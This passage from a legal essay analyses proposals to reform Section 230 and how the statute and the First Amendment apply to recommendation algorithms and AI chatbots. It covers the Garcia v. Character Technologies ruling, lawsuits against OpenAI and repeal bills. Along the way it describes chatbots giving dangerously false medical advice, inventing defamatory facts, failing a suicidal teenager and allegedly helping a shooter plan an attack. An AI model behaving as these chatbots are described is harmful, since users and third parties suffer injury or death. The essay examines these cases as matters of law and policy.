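Masnick's main objection is about innovation. In Techdirt's *No, Internet Companies Do Not Get A 'Free Pass'* (2019), he argued that nobody would know what "reasonable" meant until courts had decided many expensive cases, and that those decisions would then "lock in" certain approaches. Citron and Franks answer that the standard is elastic, so what counts as reasonable will change as technology and moderation practices change.

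Lawyers are likely to be cautious even if the law is flexible. In a later reply to Citron, which Above the Law republished, Masnick predicted that lawyers would tell small sites to copy the biggest companies, whose methods a court would already have approved. Armijo expects juries to have the same effect. He argues that if Uber tracks its drivers' locations for safety, a jury may well find any other ride service unreasonable for not doing the same. Citron and Franks's instruction to consider a platform's size should help, but a start-up would have to trust a jury to follow it.

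Armijo also raises constitutional objections. He argues that moderation is itself protected speech, a point the Supreme Court's *Moody* decision has since strengthened. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what the books contained. Armijo thinks a reasonableness rule would likewise amount to strict liability in practice, because juries tend to see a harm as foreseeable once it has happened. He adds that under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Constitution protects advocacy of violence unless it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Much extremist material is therefore lawful, so a duty to address "unlawful uses" would not cover it.

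Citron and Franks do not answer Armijo directly, but they stress that platforms would not be strictly liable and that plaintiffs would still need a recognized legal claim. This is a fair response to the argument from *Smith*. American law already lets private individuals sue newspapers for careless falsehoods, so a standard of fault is not unconstitutional merely because the defendant publishes speech. The First Amendment would defeat some of the suits the condition allowed, but that would not make the condition itself invalid.

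Armijo raises a more awkward objection based on ordinary tort law, which often distinguishes doing harm from failing to prevent it. In 1970 an Ohio court held that the owners of a building were not liable for defamatory graffiti on its wall, even though the plaintiff had told them about it, because leaving it there was not a "positive act". A California court had taken a different view in a 1952 case about a tavern's bathroom wall. Victims who got past Section 230 could still lose in states that followed the Ohio approach.

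### The SAFE TECH Act

In February 2021, Senators Mark Warner, Mazie Hirono and Amy Klobuchar announced a bill that combined several kinds of reform. The version they reintroduced two years later, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE TECH Act* (2023), is almost identical. It would replace "information" with "speech" in Section 230(c)(1), as Citron and Franks had recommended, but would not require the speech to be protected. The defendant would have to prove that the suit treated it as the publisher or speaker of someone else's speech.

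The bill would also remove Section 230's protection when a service had accepted payment to make the speech available, or when a plaintiff sought a court order against material likely to cause irreparable harm. It would make further exceptions for civil rights and antitrust law, wrongful death, certain international human rights claims, and stalking or harassment based on traits such as race or sex.

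The article opposes carve-outs like these, yet Citron and Franks both welcomed the bill. In a joint statement in *Warner, Hirono, Klobuchar Announce the SAFE TECH Act to Reform Section 230* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2021), they praised its "urgently needed provisions". Citron later disclosed that she and Franks had worked with congressional staff on the bill, and wrote that she would support such exceptions if Congress were willing to adopt them.

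The position is less inconsistent than it looks because the bill, unlike FOSTA, does not make immunity depend on what a platform knew, so a platform would gain less by not checking what its users post. The exceptions would also cover cases that the change in wording would not. A wrongful-death claim against Armslist could have gone ahead even if the gun listing was speech. But even this long list of exceptions is open to the objection that carve-outs leave other victims waiting.

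Masnick attacked the bill in Techdirt's *Now It's The Democrats Turn To Destroy The Open Internet*. His main worry is that platforms would lose early dismissal. If the platform had to prove its defense, he argues, many cases would go to a jury, each costing at least a million dollars, and platforms would avoid that by deleting whatever people complained about. He also points out that CompuServe and Prodigy were paid services, so the payment clause could exclude the cases that led to Section 230.

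The payment clause is a real problem because its wording could easily extend to web hosting, although Warner's office said that it covered paid content such as advertisements and marketplace listings. Masnick overstates the threat to early dismissal. A judge can still dismiss a case early if the complaint itself establishes the defense, as it would when a plaintiff like Zeran says that a stranger wrote the post. The threat would arise mainly when the parties disputed whether something was speech, who had created it or who had paid for it, and the bill would produce more such disputes.

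### Citron narrows, Franks broadens

By 2023 Citron had become more cautious, citing the failure of FOSTA and the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. She feared that a clumsy amendment would lead platforms to delete information about reproductive health.

Her new proposal leaves Section 230(c)(2) alone. It would exclude from Section 230(c)(1) any site that deliberately solicits, encourages or keeps up material that it knows or has reason to believe is stalking, harassment or an intimate privacy violation. Citron keeps the reasonable-steps condition for other platforms, but only in suits over those same harms, and she wants Congress to say what the steps are. A platform would have to:

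- give people a way to report the abuse;
- have a process for dealing with reports;
- try to prevent the abuse from recurring;
- keep logs that help victims to identify their abusers;
- remove intimate images, real or fake, that someone has posted without the subject's consent;
- remove content that a court has found unlawful.

The list responds to Goldman better than the 2020 article did, because companies would know much more about what the law required. But it makes Masnick's objection harder to answer, because writing the steps into a statute locks them in. Citron would therefore let the Federal Trade Commission or another agency update the duties. Her focus on a few harms also creates the kind of hierarchy that she and Franks had criticized in carve-outs.

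Citron concedes that platforms would lose early dismissal in these cases, settle some weak claims and remove some lawful posts, which she calls "a risk worth taking". She suggests that judges might decide after limited fact-finding whether a platform qualified for the shield, as they do in disputes over jurisdiction, but she is unsure whether the constitutional right to a jury would allow it.

In her 2024 testimony, Franks kept the change from "information" to "speech" and the exclusion of Bad Samaritans, but did not include a reasonable-steps condition. Her version of Section 230(c)(1) would protect a platform only for speech "wholly provided by" someone else. The platform would lose that protection if it intentionally encouraged, solicited or earned revenue from the speech, or if it showed deliberate indifference to the harm the speech caused. A company with good practices overall could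 therefore lose that protection by deliberately ignoring a single complaint.

Franks's proposal goes well beyond the 2020 article in two respects. The article's test concerned indifference to unlawful content or conduct, while her proposal covers harm, which lawful speech can also cause. Her revenue test is even broader. A platform funded by advertising earns money from nearly everything its users post, so a literal reading would leave Facebook or YouTube with very little protection. Courts could limit the test to money tied to a particular post, such as a fee for publishing it, but Franks's wording does not require them to.

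## How the argument fares with algorithms and AI chatbots

Citron and Franks wrote about platforms that carry what people post. Many of the harder cases since then have involved services that choose what each user sees, and chatbots that write their own replies. Few scholars have applied the article to these cases. Citron and Franks's later proposals have no separate rule for chatbots, although Citron's 2023 list would require platforms to take down fake intimate images, which AI has made easy to produce. Judges have mostly addressed the same questions independently.

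### When a recommendation is the platform's own speech

In December 2021 Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died after attempting a dangerous challenge circulating on TikTok. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on her For You Page, the feed of videos the app picks for each user. Her mother sued for negligence and defective design. A federal trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230 because another user had made the video.

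In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived much of the case. Judge Patty Shwartz relied on *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court had treated the arrangement of a feed as a platform's own expression. She concluded that if recommending a video is TikTok's expression, a claim about the recommendation concerns TikTok's own speech. Section 230(c)(1) covers only information that someone else provided. She suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video through a search.

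Citron and Franks complain that platforms win immunity by having their activities treated as speech, but TikTok lost its immunity because a court treated its activity as TikTok's own speech. Changing "information" to "speech" in the statute, as they propose, would have made no difference, since the dispute was about whose speech it was.

The decision is open to two objections. First, the majority in *Moody* set aside feeds that respond only to how users behave, so it did not settle whether every recommendation is expressive. Second, choosing what to show people is a large part of what publishers do, and Section 230(c)(1) forbids treating a platform as the publisher of other people's material. If each choice makes the material the platform's own speech, little of that protection is left. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which also decided Zeran's case, ruled for Facebook in a suit over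 recommendations of extremist posts, and treated arranging and recommending content as part of publishing it.

The Fourth Circuit's reading fits the word "publisher" better, but it protects some design choices that Citron and Franks object to, such as features that make illegal activity more visible.

### Who wrote the answer, and is it speech?

Unlike a feed, a chatbot composes the text. This raises the question of whether the content came from the company that runs the chatbot or from another information content provider, and the separate question of whether the output is speech at all. Citron and Franks's proposed change of wording affects only the second question.

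Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot tells her the combination is safe. She takes both, bleeds badly and sues the chatbot company for negligence.

The company built and ran the model that produced the sentence that hurt her. It could argue that other people wrote the training text and that she wrote the question, but her question did not contain the mistake, and perhaps no website did either. Under the test from the Roommates.com case, the company would probably have contributed materially to whatever was unlawful about the answer, and so would lose Section 230's protection.

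Small changes to the facts could reverse that result. If the chatbot had accurately quoted a medical website and linked to it, it would have acted much like a search engine. If the woman had pasted in a false accusation against a neighbor and asked the chatbot to fix the grammar, she would have supplied the defamatory content.

A court would probably count the chatbot's answer as speech, because it makes a claim about medicine in words. In that case the article's amendment would change nothing. If a court decided that the answer was not speech, the company could still try to use the present statute, which covers "information", but not the amended one. The amendment would therefore matter only if someone else had provided the answer and the answer was not speech. That combination is unlikely for a chatbot that gives advice, but more plausible for an AI agent that makes purchases or bookings.

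Franks's 2024 wording applies to chatbots much more directly. It would protect a platform only for speech "wholly provided by" someone else, so a company would lose its protection if its model supplied any of the answer. The company might lose protection even in the grammar example, because the finished text would not be wholly the user's.

An AI company without Section 230's protection could still win the case. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and that the ideas in a book are not a product. The AI company would surely cite that case. The woman could reply that the company resembles the encyclopedia's authors more than its publisher, because it made the chatbot that wrote the answer.

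### The dispute over AI output

Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, maintains in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that when someone challenges content that ChatGPT has created, Section 230 "will not be a defense". Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though a remark at a hearing is not a ruling. Matt Perault expected the same result in *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT* (2023), and predicted that AI products would bring the liability that critics of the statute had long wanted.

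*Sorry Sydney*, from the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge, makes a policy argument that lawsuits are one of the few existing checks on companies that rush risky models to market. If Section 230 shielded these companies, they would take the profits and leave other people to bear the harm. Citron and Franks make the same moral hazard argument about platforms, but it is stronger for AI companies because they make what causes the harm.

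According to Reason, the law professor Eugene Volokh warned that Section 230 immunity for libel by chatbots could cut off recourse "against anyone". When a person posts a false claim on a social network, Section 230 protects the network, but the victim can still sue the person. If a chatbot generates the false claim, there may be no person to sue. Treating the chatbot as a separate information content provider would not help the victim, since nobody can collect damages from a chatbot.

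The best-known defender of Section 230 protection for chatbots is Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron. In a 2023 essay for Techdirt, she argued that a chatbot draws on third-party information and responds to users' requests, much as a search engine does when it writes a preview of a web page. Reason reports her view that chatbots are not autonomous actors. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability* adds that Congress expected the internet to keep changing and wanted the law to accommodate new technology.

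Miers's argument works best for summaries of search results and for text that a user largely dictates. It works badly for invented facts, because the training data did not contain them and the user did not ask for them. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, examined defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death, and concluded that the analysis depends heavily on how a system works. That seems right, because a single product may quote a source in one sentence and invent a fact in the next, and a court could protect the company for the first but not the second.

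Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers the output of generative AI. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, no court had explicitly extended the statute that far. In May 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster still described it as a "battleground" in disputes over AI output.

### A bill to exclude AI

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Their bill would have stopped Section 230 from blocking a civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct involved a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. It would have kept the protection for good-faith moderation. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a recorded vote. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired with that Congress.

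American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* recounts critics' claim that such liability would damage American innovation and competitiveness. The think tank also considers the opposite policy, a law that protects developers from liability for content that users direct a model to make, and warns that this could let harmful material spread. It criticizes both policies for avoiding the question of whether the AI materially contributed to the content.

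That is a fair criticism of the bill. If Cox is right, Section 230 already excludes most text that a chatbot composes, so the bill would mainly have affected borderline cases. It might have covered the grammar example, in which the user supplied the accusation and the chatbot only corrected the writing. The bill was also a carve-out, though for a technology rather than a harm. Two people injured by the same false medical advice could have had different rights depending on whether a stranger or a chatbot wrote it.

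### What the judge decided in Garcia

The most discussed ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came from a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the app had no mechanism to protect her son or alert an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts.

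On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. Garcia had sued under Florida law, with claims including product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway's analysis of that defense does not involve Section 230.

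Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights, much as earlier courts had let a beer seller rely on its customers'. But she held that the company still had to show that the output was speech, and that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, generates a chatbot's text.) The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment covers. Conway asked how they were alike, and in particular whether the output was expressive.

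Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it merely tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this situation than to people writing an algorithm to carry out their own editorial choice. She was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage of the case.

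She left open whether the output was speech. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, before the parties had presented evidence, and the company could raise the point again later. She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, and not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

Judge Conway did not cite the article in her discussion of speech, but her approach supports part of it. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment, and she required it to argue that its output was speech. Citron and Franks say Section 230 lets platforms skip that step.

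Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls her doubt plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the real question is who is speaking, and that the defendants made their case harder by invoking the listeners' rights instead of their own. He suggests they may have done so because claiming to publish the output could have made it harder to deny being its publisher in a defamation case. AI companies face a similar problem with Section 230, which favors them if the words are someone else's, while the First Amendment helps them most directly if the words are their own.

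Goldman is probably right that most courts will treat a chatbot's conversation as speech, because readers get ideas from it and the First Amendment protects readers too. He is less convincing when he rejects Conway's distinction between an app's design and its content. He argues that design is expression and that the Constitution forbids the government from requiring age checks online. A month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to verify their visitors' ages. That decision contradicts Goldman's categorical rule against age checks, though it does not settle what a chatbot company must do.

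In federal court a defendant can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. In June 2025 two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The case was still before the trial court in September, when Garcia testified. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order refusing to dismiss the case, and it does not bind other judges.

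### How OpenAI has defended itself

OpenAI's reported defenses in 2026 have not centered on Section 230. Several suits concern the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT beforehand. In May 2026, the widow of one victim sued OpenAI, claiming negligence, defective design and failure to warn. As News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) reports, she argued in advance against a possible Section 230 defense.

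OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow has also had to answer a First Amendment defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Law360's summaries do not mention Section 230, but OpenAI may still have raised it. The company had listed the statute among its defenses in November 2025, in a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager.

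These defenses would mostly survive a repeal of Section 230 because they depend on ordinary tort law and the Constitution. Armijo had already warned that victims of online abuse could lose on those grounds.

State attorneys general have chosen claims that avoid much of the difficulty. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Texas filed a consumer protection suit later that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

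Bernard and Hendrix wrote four days after the October 14 filings and covered the states' allegations but not OpenAI's defenses in court. Section 230 would be a weak defense against the main charge, because a company that advertises its product as safe is providing that information itself. The First Amendment also doesn't protect misleading advertising, so the states can largely avoid the question of whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. They would still have to prove that OpenAI's statements were deceptive, and some of the evidence would be the harmful answers themselves.

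### Late appeals and repeal

Even a platform with a good Section 230 defense may now have to wait longer for an appeals court to consider that defense. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faces a large group of lawsuits over harm to young users. A trial judge refused to let Section 230 block some of the claims, and Meta tried to appeal immediately.

A defendant must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. Courts make an exception when the law protects a defendant from being sued at all, because a trial would destroy that protection even if the defendant later won. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability, so the exception did not apply.

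Masnick and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which often defends Section 230 in court, criticized the ruling. A platform that should have won at the start may have to pay for a trial before it can get the judge's mistake corrected, and the cost may push it to settle. The ruling matters especially because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where many of the largest technology companies are based.

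But trial judges can still dismiss weak cases early, so the ruling harms platforms less than ending early dismissal would. It affects platforms whose motions a judge has already denied, and they can still ask for permission to appeal at once, as the two groups urged in Garcia's case. The ruling also slightly weakens one objection to Citron and Franks, because some of the delay that critics expect from a reasonable-steps condition now exists without one.

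In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. Supporters of such "sunset" bills hope that a deadline will force technology companies to negotiate a replacement. Cistulli (2026), a law review article on AI platforms, includes a sunset among possible federal reforms. Section 230 was still in force when the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026, and neither chamber appears to have passed a repeal bill.

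Representative Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, has cited the Florida State shooting as a reason to repeal Section 230. Gadget Review's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT Helped Plan FSU Shooting* quotes him as saying the gunman's possible use of ChatGPT "should raise serious red flags". The shooting is a weak argument for repeal because, if ChatGPT wrote the answers, the law probably does not protect OpenAI now. Repeal would mainly affect services that carry other people's posts.

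For those services, repeal would remove the protection that Citron and Franks want to keep for responsible moderators. Courts might return to the Prodigy rule, which penalized platforms for moderating. A sunset that produced a better statute would suit Citron and Franks. But in 2020 they doubted that a deadlocked Congress could keep a list of carve-outs up to date, and a sunset bill would require the same Congress to write a whole new law by a deadline.
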